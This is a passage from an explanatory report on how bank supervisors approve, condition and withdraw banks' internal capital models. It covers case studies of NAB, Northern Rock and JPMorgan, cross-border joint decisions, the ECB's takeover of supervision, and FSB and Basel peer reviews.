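A large euro-area bank may ask to use its own model, instead of the standardised approach, for a desk that trades company bonds. The ECB (2025) explains in its guide to internal models how it judges such requests under European Union law. The guide, which is more than 360 pages long, does not add to the law, and banks may comply in ways other than those the ECB calls best practice. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026) describes the June 2026 edition as a one-off update. That edition removed the material on how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting, because new European guidelines on the subject are due.

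The bank must first document the model well enough for a qualified outsider to understand its methods and limitations and rebuild it independently. An investigator can then test the builders' claims about it.

Next, a validation team inside the bank examines the model. The ECB accepts three ways of separating this team from the builders: two units under different senior managers, two units under the same senior manager, or different people within one unit. The ECB expects large and complex banks to choose the first, and thinks the last could suit small entities that are not systemically important. Validators who share a boss with the builders may not press their objections hard if that boss wants the model approved.

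The Basel Committee's current rules for trading models require validators to test the model on hypothetical portfolios designed to expose particular weaknesses, not just rely on past results. For the bond desk, they might invent a portfolio that holds a company's ten-year bonds and an equal-sized bet against its two-year bonds. A crude model would treat the two positions as cancelling out and calculate almost no risk, although the prices of the two bonds can move differently. Another portfolio might put most of the money into a single company, to test whether the model captures the risk of concentration.

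The bank then applies, and must state in writing which desks it wants to include, which it wants to leave out, and why. Any desk it leaves out must stay on the standardised approach for at least a year, which makes it harder for the bank to switch methods whenever the other would require less capital.

The ECB sends a team to investigate the model. The Basel Committee's minimum list for such outside reviews requires reviewers to confirm that the bank's own validation process is working, that qualified people independent of the traders have checked the formulas, and that the model's structure suits the bank's business and the places where it operates. Reviewers also look at the results of backtests and attribution tests and check that they can trace the data through the system.

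Much of the investigation consists of reviewing the bank's own checks. This spares the investigators from repeating every calculation, but they can miss whatever the bank's validators missed. The investigators report the faults they find, and the ECB decides whether to approve the model and on what terms.

A supervisor may first require a period of live testing, in which the bank runs the new model every day while the old method still sets its capital. Suppose the trial lasts six months, or about 125 trading days, and the supervisor refuses any model with four or more exceptions. A correct model, whose VaR covers 99% of days, would fail about 4% of the time, but a model that covers only 98% would pass about 76% of the time. The trial is better at catching gross errors and practical faults, such as missing data or a calculation that depends on someone copying figures by hand.

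After approval, the validators must re-examine the model at least once a year, and the bank runs the backtest and the attribution test on each desk every quarter. Daily risk reports must go to managers with enough authority to make traders cut their positions. The ECB expects the bank to keep a register that lists each model's owner, main weaknesses, changes and any restrictions on its use. The register should also include models bought from outside firms.

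A bank needs fresh approval before it makes any significant change to an approved model. This rule is harder to apply to machine learning models, some of which adjust automatically to new data. The bank could hardly use such a model if every adjustment needed approval, but without any further approval the model could gradually become quite different from the one the supervisor approved. The ECB asks banks to write down criteria for telling a real change from routine maintenance. It also treats the use of machine learning as a reason to class a model as more complex, and it usually expects more complex models to be validated more thoroughly.

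All this can take years. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, spent two and a half years getting approval for its loan models.

### The decisions between yes and no

Few models are perfect, so a supervisor that could only approve or refuse them would have to overlook many faults or refuse many useful models. The table shows some of the supervisor's options for the bank in the earlier example, which has €100 billion of loans with a standardised risk weight of 100% and a modelled risk weight of 50%. The size of the add-on and the share of excluded loans are invented.

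| Decision | What happens | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | The model covers all the loans | €4.0 billion |
| Approval with a deadline | The bank uses the model but must repair a fault by a set date | €4.0 billion |
| Approval with an add-on | The supervisor raises modelled risk-weighted assets by 10% | €4.4 billion |
| Approval with a limit on use | A quarter of the loans stay on the standardised approach | €5.0 billion |
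| Refusal or withdrawal | All the loans go on the standardised approach | €8.0 billion |

A deadline alone gives the bank little reason to hurry, because it keeps the full benefit of the low figure until the date arrives. An add-on costs it money every day the fault remains. If capital costs seven percentage points more than debt, the 10% add-on costs the bank about €28 million a year, and losing the model would cost about €280 million a year. But an output floor of 72.5% would require €5.8 billion of capital in each of the first four rows, so the add-on would have no effect unless the supervisor imposed it on top of the floor.

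For trading models, a supervisor can raise the multiplier on top of the automatic increase for exceptions. The current Basel rules also let it withdraw permission from a single desk. The yearly independent review has to be detailed enough to show which desks a fault affects, so the supervisor can act against a bond desk, for example, while leaving a sound currency model in use.

The standardised approach makes these threats credible. Without it, a supervisor that doubted a model would have to either accept a number it did not trust or stop the business, and it would rarely stop a large bank from lending over a statistical dispute. The higher capital requirement under the standardised approach also gives the bank a reason to repair the model and apply again.

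The fallback works only if the bank can calculate the standardised figure promptly and afford the result. In the example, withdrawing the model doubles the minimum. A profitable bank could raise the money or shrink gradually, but a weak one might have to cut its lending during a recession. The supervisor may therefore hesitate to withdraw a model that has plainly failed. The fines in the precommitment proposal had much the same problem.

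### National Australia Bank loses its trading model

In the last three months of 2003, four currency options traders at National Australia Bank bet that the Australian and New Zealand dollars would fall against the US dollar, but both rose sharply. *NAB gets regulator's nod to resume risk modelling* reports that the traders exploited weaknesses in the bank's systems and entered fictitious transactions. The bank lost A$360 million. According to *Report damns NAB's internal controls while regulator demands changes*, the traders had routinely breached their risk limits.

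The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the bank's supervisor, issued its findings in March 2004. *NAB releases Apra report* describes how APRA withdrew permission for the bank's trading model, partly because the model's VaR for the currency options was inaccurate, and moved the bank to the standard method. APRA also barred the bank from trading currency options on its own account or with corporate customers until it had fixed the problems. The bank had until the end of April to produce a formal policy on risk limits.

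APRA suspected that the weaknesses went beyond one desk. It told the bank's internal auditors to search the other trading desks urgently for similar faults, according to Finextra's *NAB ordered to urgently review IT systems*. The bank could not produce any documents about upgrades made to one of its systems since installing it in 2000.

APRA also raised the bank's capital target to 10% of risk-weighted assets. In September 2003 the bank had A$24.5 billion of capital against A$252.4 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9.7%. On those figures it was about A$0.7 billion short of the new target, roughly twice what the traders had lost.

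S&P Global Ratings' *NAB's Flexibility Restrained After APRA's Report into Currency Options Trading* (2004) concluded that these penalties would have no immediate detrimental effect on the bank, so APRA could act firmly without endangering it. The bank went without its internal model for almost three years. Money Management's *NAB puts foreign currency trading option issue to bed* reports that it could use the model again from 1 January 2007, after APRA had signed off on the last of the required repairs.

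Withdrawal worked as a sanction and as a way to force repairs, but it came after the loss, when earlier checks had already failed. The bank did not enforce its own limits, and APRA had allowed it to use a model that measured options badly. VaR is only as accurate as the positions entered into it, and these included invented trades, so a better model would not have been enough.

### Northern Rock gets approval and then a run

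Northern Rock had £101 billion of assets at the end of 2006, most of them home loans. On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British supervisor, told the bank it could use its own models under Basel II. The bank announced the effect in its interim results on 25 July, quoted in the blog post *Northern Rock* (2007). Its risk-weighted assets for June fell from about £33.9 billion under the old rules to £18.9 billion, a 44% reduction. The risk weight on its home loans dropped from 50% to about 15%.

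At 8%, the minimum capital fell from £2.7 billion to £1.5 billion, before any extra requirements. The bank raised its interim dividend by 30% and said it expected to return up to £300–400 million of capital to shareholders over three to four years. It also planned to keep growing. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* (2007) reports that the chief executive said the bank was still lending aggressively.

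Two weeks later, on 9 August, the markets that financed most of that lending stopped functioning. Ordinary savers supplied only about 22% of Northern Rock's funding. The bank raised much of the rest by selling securities backed by its mortgages, and it had to keep selling new ones as the old ones matured. By September it could not. On 13 September news came out that the Bank of England would provide emergency support, and the next day savers queued outside the branches to withdraw their money. The run stopped after the government promised to guarantee the deposits.

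Northern Rock ran out of funding before many of its borrowers had a chance to default, so the run does not show that its loan models were wrong. The higher dividend had not taken any cash out of the bank by then, because payment was not due until 26 October.

But there were reasons to be cautious about a weight of 15%. Around a third of the bank's lending was less than two years old, and about a quarter was to first-time buyers or others with little equity in their homes. Low past arrears were weak evidence of how these borrowers would cope with falling house prices. The £1.5 billion minimum also equalled only about 1.5% of the bank's total assets. Today's leverage ratio would have required about £3 billion, regardless of the models' results.

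In July, after approving the models, the FSA told Northern Rock that it was unhappy with the bank's stress tests and wanted more work on what would happen in a liquidity crisis. The chief executive thought the request was mainly about credit losses, such as those from a 40% fall in house prices. Meanwhile, the bank was telling shareholders that it had capital to spare.

The FSA could have approved the models but made the bank keep the freed capital until it had improved its stress tests. That would not have replaced the lost funding, but it would have left the bank with more capital to absorb the mortgage losses that investors feared. Instead, approval of a loan model allowed the whole bank to run with less capital, although that approval had not settled whether the bank could keep funding itself.

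The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, mainly blamed Northern Rock's directors and their "reckless business model", but also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". The FSA's own review partly agreed. According to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, the team responsible had paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets deteriorated, its managers had not supervised it properly, and nobody had kept records of some key meetings.

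### JPMorgan changes its model in the middle of a breach

In December 2011 JPMorgan told its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, to reduce its risk-weighted assets. One of the office's portfolios held credit derivatives, whose value depends on the creditworthiness of companies. The traders estimated that selling enough of them would cost between $400 million and $516 million. They decided instead to buy more derivatives, which were supposed to offset the risk of those they already had.

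The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened next from almost 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded conversations and message exchanges. The portfolio's net notional size, the face amount used to calculate payments, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits for four days, and the bank reported the breach to its chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

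The office's analysts had concluded that the existing VaR model overstated risk, and in late January, during the breach, the office hurriedly adopted a new one. The portfolio's reported VaR immediately fell by 50%, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to take much more risk. JPMorgan should have obtained approval for the new model from its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), but did not. The bank later found that the model contained calculation errors and relied on manual data entry, and it went back to the old model on 10 May.

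The complaint about the old model was plausible, since banks' VaR had often been too high in calm markets. A validator could have tested it by running both models side by side for a few months. But the office changed models when the old one was restricting its activities, without an OCC examination or a live trial.

The OCC knew very little about the trades, and JPMorgan told it almost nothing about the portfolio until the press reported on them in April. The portfolio had already grown more than tenfold in 2011. A supervisor can refuse a model change only if the bank asks for permission or the supervisor notices the change on its own. Seeing the reported risk of a growing portfolio fall by half would have given the OCC a strong reason to ask questions.

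Another of the bank's models, the comprehensive risk measure, had produced a much better warning. It estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets, at 99% confidence. At the end of February it put the office's possible loss at $6.3 billion, more than four times the figure of seven weeks earlier. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter from Senator Carl Levin to US regulators, describes how the bank's head of quantitative research defended the result and traced it to $33 billion of newly added derivatives. A senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed the result as "garbage".

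In March the office bought another $40 billion of derivatives. Its head stopped the trading on 23 March, but by the end of the year losses had reached at least $6.2 billion. The close match with $6.3 billion is partly luck, because a 99% figure estimates an extreme loss rather than the likely one. The sudden jump was still a good reason to stop and investigate. Levin argued that the warning came early enough to prevent the disastrous trades of late March.

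JPMorgan used this measure to calculate capital but not to manage risk from day to day. The use test is meant to prevent something close to this, but here the regulatory model gave the more alarming figure and the people running the portfolio ignored it. Between January and April the office also breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times, and managers largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

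Daily results were not a dependable check either, because the traders had begun to value their positions at unusually favourable prices. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but the losses would have been $593 million at the midpoint of market prices, which they had normally used. A backtest relies on reported losses, so traders who understate a bad day's loss can keep it from counting as an exception.

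Levin urged regulators to give banks less freedom over their models and to promote standardised ones that incorporate best practice. This would make it harder for a trading office to replace an inconvenient model. It could also have a drawback, since the $6.3 billion warning came from a model that JPMorgan's own researchers had developed. Levin also questioned whether a bank should have one VaR model for its regulator and another for its managers. The Basel Committee's current rules still allow the two to differ, but require them to share the same core design and cover the same risk factors.

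## Models used in several countries

A supervisor can approve or restrict a model only for the banks it oversees. But a large banking group may use the same loan model in a dozen countries, often through subsidiaries, which are separate companies with their own capital and depositors. If each country's supervisor examined the model independently, the group could face a dozen investigations and need to run a dozen versions of the model. If one supervisor decided for all the countries, the others would have to trust an authority that is not accountable to the depositors or taxpayers in their countries.

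Banks with trading models had faced this problem since 1996. Basel II made it much bigger by extending models to ordinary loans and applying the rules at each level of a group, so a bank could need one approval for the whole group and others for its subsidiaries.

### What home and host supervisors want

The home supervisor, in the country where a banking group is based, is responsible for the group as a whole. It wants the model to be accurate overall and the group to use it consistently, since a group that can pick a different method in each country may pick whichever requires the least capital. A host supervisor, in another country where the group operates, is responsible for the local subsidiary. It wants the model to fit local borrowers. It also wants the subsidiary to have enough capital of its own, because the parent may be unable or unwilling to rescue it.

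Home and host supervisors may disagree about how much a subsidiary matters. The Basel Committee's *Home-host information sharing for effective Basel II implementation* (2006) notes that in several countries the largest retail bank is a foreign-owned subsidiary, which may be only a small part of its group. The home supervisor may then leave the model's local assumptions unchecked because they barely affect the group's result, but the host supervisor needs someone to check them.

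The Basel Committee's *High-level principles for the cross-border implementation of the New Accord* (2003) left the legal responsibilities of home and host supervisors unchanged. The home supervisor has the final say on the group's consolidated figure, but each subsidiary must also satisfy its host supervisor. The principles divide the review according to how the group is run. If head office manages risk centrally and uses the same techniques everywhere, the home supervisor will probably be better placed to lead, and a host may rely entirely on its review. If a subsidiary has its own techniques or manages a worldwide business line, the host may be better placed. A host may also have good reason to reject the group's approach, for example if its own law does not allow it or if the home supervisor does not oversee the whole group effectively.

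A host supervisor that relies on the home supervisor's review of a model needs to know what the review covered. In 2006 the Basel Committee suggested that the home supervisor share the relevant parts of the bank's application, a summary of its own assessment, a description of the work behind it, and any conditions it imposed, with its reasons. The Committee also suggested that hosts do extra tests only in limited or rare cases, mainly for significant subsidiaries. Some hosts have little choice but to rely on the home supervisor, because they lack the knowledge or staff to assess a complex model.

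### The European Union's joint decision

Under the Basel principles, a model can win approval for the group and still fail to win it for a subsidiary. European Union law requires a single decision for both. *Directive 2006/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the council* (2006) set out the procedure. Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Regulation, kept it and added a mediator. The steps are:

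1. The parent and its subsidiaries apply to the home supervisor only.
2. The home supervisor forwards the complete application to the hosts without delay. A six-month limit runs from the day it received the complete application, and it confirms that date to prevent disputes.
3. The supervisors consult one another through the bank's supervisory college, the standing group of its home and host supervisors. They must do everything in their power to agree within the six months on whether to grant permission and on what terms.
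4. If they agree, the home supervisor gives the bank one decision with full reasons.
5. If they do not agree, the home supervisor decides alone, taking account of the hosts' views and reservations.
6. In either case, the hosts must apply the decision in their own countries.

Under the 2006 procedure, a host supervisor that failed to persuade the home supervisor had no further recourse. Under the regulation, any of the supervisors can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that promotes consistent bank supervision, before the six months are up. The home supervisor must then wait for the EBA, which has one month to rule, and follow its ruling. The voting members of the EBA's board are the heads of the national supervisors, so a dissatisfied host is asking its peers to overrule another national supervisor.

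A host supervisor cannot block a model simply by refusing to agree, so it has a reason to negotiate early. The home supervisor also has a reason to compromise, because the EBA might rule against it. Still, the rules favour the home supervisor, whose decision stands if nobody asks for mediation.

Supervisors rarely ask EBA to mediate. EBA's *Mediation* lists only two binding decisions, and neither concerned an internal model. The first, in 2018, dealt with plans for handling the failure of two banking groups, and the second, in 2023, involved the Spanish and Belgian deposit guarantee funds. According to EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026), no supervisor requested mediation in 2025. The possibility of mediation may be enough to make supervisors compromise. But host supervisors may give way because they expect to lose, or because they depend on the home supervisor for information and do not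 want to damage the relationship.

### A host objects to the group's model

Suppose a banking group has €200 billion of loans to companies, of which €4 billion belong to a subsidiary that is one of the host country's largest lenders. The group's model gives all the loans a probability of default (PD) of 1%. The host supervisor has records from a local recession and believes the correct figure for its country is 3%.

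Both supervisors could be right. If the PD is 3% at the subsidiary and about 0.96% in the rest of the group, the group's average is still 1%. A test on the whole group's defaults would then show no problem.

The table applies the Basel II formula to the subsidiary's loans, with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

| | Group's estimate | Host's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 1% | 3% |
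| Risk weight | 92% | 128% |
| Subsidiary's minimum capital | €295 million | €411 million |
| Subsidiary's loss in the formula's bad year | €252 million | €406 million |

The host wants the subsidiary to have €116 million more capital, an increase of 39%. That is less than 1% of the roughly €14.8 billion the group needs, so the home supervisor could reasonably consider it minor. But if the host is right, a subsidiary with €295 million of capital and €18 million of provisions would be more than €90 million short in the bad year. The parent could normally afford to cover the gap, but as a shareholder it generally has no legal duty to do so, and it might be in trouble itself by then.

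The supervisors could settle the dispute by approving the model on condition that the group estimates a separate PD for the host country. They could also leave the subsidiary's loans on the standardised approach, but this would help the host less than it might expect, because at a risk weight of 100% the subsidiary would need €320 million, still far below €411 million.

If the home supervisor rejects any condition, the host must refer the matter to the EBA before the six months end. After that, it must accept the model. The host could still try to raise the subsidiary's capital requirement through a separate decision. According to an EBA consultation paper, EU supervisors also try to agree on the capital each company in a group needs. If they fail, the host sets the requirement for its own subsidiary, again subject to mediation. It could therefore apply the group's model and impose an add-on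 of €116 million.

### Colleges without a deadline or a mediator

Outside the EU, supervisors discuss a group's models in colleges too, but they generally have no deadline for a joint decision and nobody to settle a dispute. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) describes colleges as permanent but flexible structures that are generally not meant to take decisions. Each supervisor keeps its own legal powers.

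The home supervisor designs the college and chooses its members. Supervisors tend to share less information in a large college, but a small one leaves out some host supervisors, so many home supervisors run a core college for the most important countries and a wider one for others. The Committee wants home supervisors to consider a subsidiary's importance in the host country as well as in the banking group, and to explain any exclusion to the host supervisor concerned.

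A host supervisor that does not trust the group's model can refuse to let the local subsidiary use it. Some hosts set local capital rules for foreign banks instead of arguing case by case. Since 2016, the United States has required foreign banks with large US subsidiaries to put them under a US holding company that meets US capital requirements on its own. The holding company can calculate its requirement with US standardised rules, even if the home supervisor has approved a model for the group. The capital rules that US regulators proposed in 2026 also cover foreign banks' US operations, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

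Local rules let a host protect its depositors without relying on another country's judgement. But capital held in one country cannot easily absorb losses in another. If a group has €10 billion of capital and must keep €2 billion in each of five subsidiaries, a €3 billion loss in one of them makes that subsidiary insolvent, although the group has more than enough to cover it. A group that kept most of the money at the parent could send it wherever losses occurred, but each host would then rely on the parent to pay and on the home supervisor to allow it.

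### What reviews of colleges have found

By June 2017, supervisors had set up colleges for more than 60 banks in 20 countries. A survey of Basel Committee members in the *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) found that information sharing had improved since 2015. Most home supervisors also said that their colleges assessed the banking group's risks together in some form.

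Hosts were less satisfied than home supervisors. They wanted more detail about the group as a whole and were unsure how much their own contributions influenced the final assessment. Most hosts admitted that they contributed little or nothing to discussions of how to prepare for a crisis. Supervisors hesitated to share information when a request gave no reason, and some faced legal limits on sharing confidential information. They often signed agreements to make sharing easier, but these were not legally binding. Since the survey relied on supervisors' opinions of their own colleges, it may well have understated the problems.

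In 2025 the EBA closely followed six of the EU's 47 colleges and attended nine meetings. It judged cooperation good overall and found the main documents complete and well reasoned. However, the home supervisor sometimes supplied most of the information and did most of the critical questioning. Some colleges circulated documents shortly before the meeting, which left members little time to prepare. Others settled parts of their joint decisions on capital and liquidity mainly in writing, with limited discussion of the proposed figures.

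These six colleges are not a representative sample, because the EBA chose them partly for variety and partly where it saw room for improvement. The findings also concern capital and liquidity decisions more than model approvals. Even so, they suggest that host supervisors with a legal right to take part in a decision do not always do so actively. A host with a small team may find it hard to challenge a home supervisor that has studied the model for months.

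### The ECB takes over in 2014

Euro area governments moved the decision on large banks' models to the ECB. The ECB is the only supranational body that decides whether a bank may use its own model to set its capital requirement.

The euro-area debt crisis made this possible. Governments such as Ireland's had borrowed heavily to rescue banks, and banks owned large amounts of their own governments' bonds. When investors began to doubt a government's ability to repay, its banks looked weaker, and the likely cost of rescuing them made the government look weaker still. In June 2012 Spain sought up to €100 billion from other euro-area countries to support its banks. That month, euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put capital directly into banks, but only once a single supervisor was in place. Countries that might have to pay for foreign banks' losses did not want to leave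 supervision to the national authorities that had failed to prevent such losses.

The leaders could use an existing treaty power instead of writing a new treaty, which every member country would have had to ratify. Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU's governments to give the ECB specific tasks in bank supervision if they agree unanimously. The power dated from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, but governments did not use it to put the ECB in charge of supervising banks until October 2013. Countries outside the euro consented after securing a change to the EBA's voting rules so that the euro-area members could not outvote them as a bloc.

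The Single Supervisory Mechanism, which consists of the ECB and the national supervisors of the participating countries, began work in November 2014. The ECB took over model approval from the home and host supervisors of large banks with subsidiaries only in the euro area, so those supervisors no longer had to negotiate joint decisions. National supervisors each still have a seat on the ECB's Supervisory Board, but the board usually decides by majority, and no single country can veto a model or insist on one. The ECB's decision *on delegation of the power to adopt decisions on internal models* (2021) let senior staff take some of these decisions without referring them to the ECB's governing bodies.

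As the single authority, the ECB could also compare models that different national supervisors had approved, and it soon began a large review of those it had inherited. But deposit insurance remained national when the ECB took over, so if the ECB approves a model that understates a subsidiary's risk, the country where the subsidiary operates may still have to pay its depositors.

The older procedure also continues for groups with subsidiaries in EU countries outside the mechanism, such as Poland and Hungary. The ECB then acts as the home supervisor in a college and must seek agreement with the hosts within six months. The EBA can mediate between them, and its rules treat the ECB like a national supervisor. Ferran (2016), in *The Existential Search of the European Banking Authority*, suggested that the EBA could serve as a bridge between the ECB and the countries that had not joined. For subsidiaries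 outside the EU, the ECB has no such procedure and must rely on persuading the host, like any other home supervisor.

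## Peer reviews by the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee since 2010

A host supervisor that relies on a foreign home supervisor usually has no way to inspect its work. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed how much damage this could do, because losses on American mortgages crippled banks in Europe, whose authorities had no say over mortgage lending in the United States. The stricter capital rules that followed gave countries another reason to watch one another, because a country that faithfully applied them put its own banks at a disadvantage against banks from countries that promised to apply them but did not.

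The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate the reforms. Its members agreed to undergo periodic peer reviews, to have the IMF assess them every five years under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), and to publish the results. According to the FSB's *Peer Reviews*, the regular programme began in 2010 and taking part is a condition of membership. The Basel Committee added its own programme, the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in 2012, but neither body can order a country to change anything.

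### How an FSB review proceeds

The FSB (2017) sets out the procedure for both types of review in its handbook:

| | Country review | Thematic review |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Usually one or two topics in one member | One topic across all members |
| Planned number | About three a year | One or two a year |
| Team, not counting FSB staff | 3–5 people | 7–8 people |
| Usual duration | 6–9 months | 9–12 months |
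| Questionnaire | Standard | Written for the topic |

The FSB conducts three country reviews a year, so each member is reviewed about once every eight years. A committee of FSB members chooses the country and the topics, favouring reforms the country has been slow to carry out and important advice from its last IMF assessment. FSB staff consult the country about the scope, which could let the country steer reviewers away from a weakness, although the committee makes the final decision.

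Other members lend the experts and pay their costs. Each expert spends about five or six weeks on a country review, so a team of five works at most about 30 weeks in total. The country has two months to answer the questionnaire, which is the team's main source of information. The team also talks to the IMF and makes a brief visit, where it can meet banks only if the country agrees. The team therefore depends heavily on what the authorities tell it about themselves, and it has little time to look into individual banks.

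FSB staff lead the drafting of each review. The draft should distinguish failures caused by a lack of staff or legal powers from those caused by unwillingness. It contains recommendations but no grades, because the IMF and the World Bank already grade countries. The authorities can correct errors and add their own comments.

The committee then discusses the draft with the country present, and the FSB's full membership approves it. One country cannot block a report that a clear majority supports. A country can ask the FSB to delete highly market-sensitive information before publication, but not material that would merely embarrass politicians.

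One or two years later, the country sends a short note on what it has done. If it is moving too slowly, the FSB can try to embarrass it into acting. The FSB's chair can write to the country, the full membership can take the matter up with it, or the FSB can publish its concerns.

### Switzerland after Credit Suisse

Switzerland had volunteered for a review of its rules for too-big-to-fail banks. The reviewers had already settled the scope when Credit Suisse's collapse in March 2023 tested those rules. The team had six experts, from Hong Kong, Australia, Italy, Britain, the United States and the euro area's authority for failing banks.

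The FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024) praised the country for requiring more capital than the international minimum. But it found the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, short of staff and powers. FINMA had about 550 employees, and only 18.5 full-time posts went to the direct supervision of Credit Suisse and UBS. Specialists and others working on the two banks brought the number to 63. After the merger, FINMA had to supervise a single bank with exposures of about twice Switzerland's annual economic output.

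FINMA also relied heavily on outside auditors who were hired and paid by the banks they examined. An auditor who feared losing a client might hesitate to tell FINMA about a serious weakness. When FINMA found poor controls at a bank, it mainly imposed add-ons and ordered the bank to fix the problems. The reviewers thought banks would have a stronger incentive to fix them if FINMA could also take action against the managers responsible. FINMA could not impose fines, could publish its enforcement cases only in exceptional circumstances, and had no clear framework for intervening before a crisis.

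The review made ten recommendations, including that Switzerland give FINMA more staff, consider having FINMA hire and pay the auditors itself, and create powers for early intervention. Another was to pass a permanent law on emergency public funding for a large bank in trouble.

The FSB had already given some of this advice in its first review of Switzerland, in 2012. That review urged FINMA to get more staff, do more inspections itself and oversee the auditors better, and suggested giving it the power to impose fines. Switzerland had made some progress by 2024, and ten more people were working on the two largest banks than in 2018. But the main gaps were still open when one of those banks failed in 2023.

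In April 2024, six weeks after the FSB review, the Swiss government responded to the crisis by proposing 22 measures, according to the law firm Homburger's *Swiss Federal Council publishes report on banking stability*. The measures covered supervision, early intervention and liquidity in a crisis, all areas where the FSB had asked for changes.

The review probably played only a small part in this. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, said it re-examined the rules because the crisis was fast and large, the state had rescued a major bank for the second time since 2008, and the bank that remained was even larger. In December 2024 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the episode had exposed weaknesses in the rules, and the Council agreed. But proposals take time to become law, and in 2025 the IMF still found significant gaps in FINMA's powers to intervene early.

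### Emergency funding for failing banks

Some country reviews cover subjects other than the supervision of banks' capital. In 2025 Spain volunteered for one on how well its financial sector could withstand cyber-attacks, according to Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber resilience*. The FSB's (2025) recommendations included a single national channel for reporting incidents. Such a review may be useful, but it does not help a foreign supervisor decide whether to trust Spain's approval of a bank's model.

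A thematic review in 2026 had more to do with Credit Suisse. It examined public backstops, the temporary government or central bank funding that keeps a failing bank running while the authorities restructure it or wind it down. The FSB's *Thematic peer review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms* (2026) set out the review's questions, such as whether countries had ensured they would use the money only as a last resort and how they would protect taxpayers from losses.

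The results came out in October. The Chinese financial news outlet Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026) reports that only four of the 19 jurisdictions fully met the international standard: the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong. The FSB rated several others materially non-compliant. In mainland China, the two funds meant to pay for bank failures were below their target size, and the central bank had not finished the practical arrangements for lending to one of them. Wood's *Q&A* (2026) also lists the European Union among those with a failing grade. Switzerland, which the FSB had told in 2024 to put its backstop into permanent law, did not fully meet the standard either.

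These ratings depart from the 2017 handbook, which left grading to others. They probably make a review harder to ignore. Caixin put the low ratings in its headline, and Wood's interview with the FSB's secretary general had a subtitle about the failing grades. A list of recommendations is much less likely to get such coverage.

### How the Basel Committee grades a country's rules

The Basel Committee has used grades in its RCAP assessments from the start. The assessments compare a country's written rules with the Basel text, and the Committee's current handbook, from November 2025, describes the process. An assessment takes about a year. The country first assesses itself, then agrees with the team leader on the scope, the timetable and a sample of banks. The banks in the sample should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of all the banks to which the standard applies.

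The assessors come from other members and must be independent of the country under review. One assessor compares the country's rules with the Basel text and flags anything that is not clearly compliant. A second drops differences in wording that would have no practical effect, and the country can explain the rest.

The team then estimates how much each remaining departure changes the sample banks' reported capital ratios. Suppose a bank has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under national rules, a ratio of 12%. If a national discount has removed €5 billion of risk-weighted assets, the ratio under the Basel text would be 11.4%. The team also considers whether a departure that is minor now could become important within about three years. It has to use judgement when it can't calculate an effect, for example when a country has left out requirements on how banks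 govern their internal models.

The output floor complicates the arithmetic because departures can matter together even when none of them matters alone. Take a bank with model-based risk-weighted assets of €60 billion and a standardised figure of €80 billion:

| | Standardised figure | Floor at 72.5% | Bank's risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | €80.0 billion | €58.0 billion | €60.0 billion |
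| After correcting one discount of €2.5 billion | €82.5 billion | €59.8 billion | €60.0 billion |
| After correcting two such discounts | €85.0 billion | €61.6 billion | €61.6 billion |

A team that tested the discounts one at a time would conclude that neither had any effect. The handbook therefore tells assessors to remove all the departures at once for the overall grade.

The grades depend on the combined effect of the departures:

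| Grade | Effect on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

Reviewers grade each part of a country's rules and the rules as a whole. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest grade for any part. A country cannot make up for a lenient rule by being stricter elsewhere, because the Basel standards are minimums.

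Until 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The new name sounds milder, although the definition still refers to a significant impact. The Committee seems to have expected some confusion, because its press releases must now state where the grade stands on the scale. If the main penalty for a poor grade is bad publicity, the milder name slightly weakens that penalty.

A separate review team checks whether the grades fit the evidence. The country or either team can escalate a dispute to the Peer Review Board, which normally consists of the Committee's chair and other senior officials. The full Committee approves the report by consensus at a meeting where the assessed country can comment but takes no part in the decision. The published report includes the country's response. Afterwards, the country has to report back only if it changes its rules, and it can then ask for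 a better grade. Later assessments normally return to the most important departures.

A country can also improve its grade before the report is published, because the team counts any changes that the country finalizes by a cut-off date about three months earlier. Countries made hundreds of such changes during the first round of capital assessments, from 2012 to 2016.

### The European Union and the United States in 2014

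In December 2014 the Basel Committee published assessments of the two largest banking systems in the West, rating the European Union materially non-compliant, the second-lowest grade, and the United States largely compliant.

Most parts of the EU's rules received one of the top two grades, but a few large departures from the Basel standards lowered the overall grade. The EU exempted banks' derivatives with many companies, pension funds and governments from the capital requirement for the risk that the other party's credit weakens. It also reduced the capital required for loans to small businesses and let banks that used internal models keep many government bonds on the standardised approach, often at a risk weight of zero.

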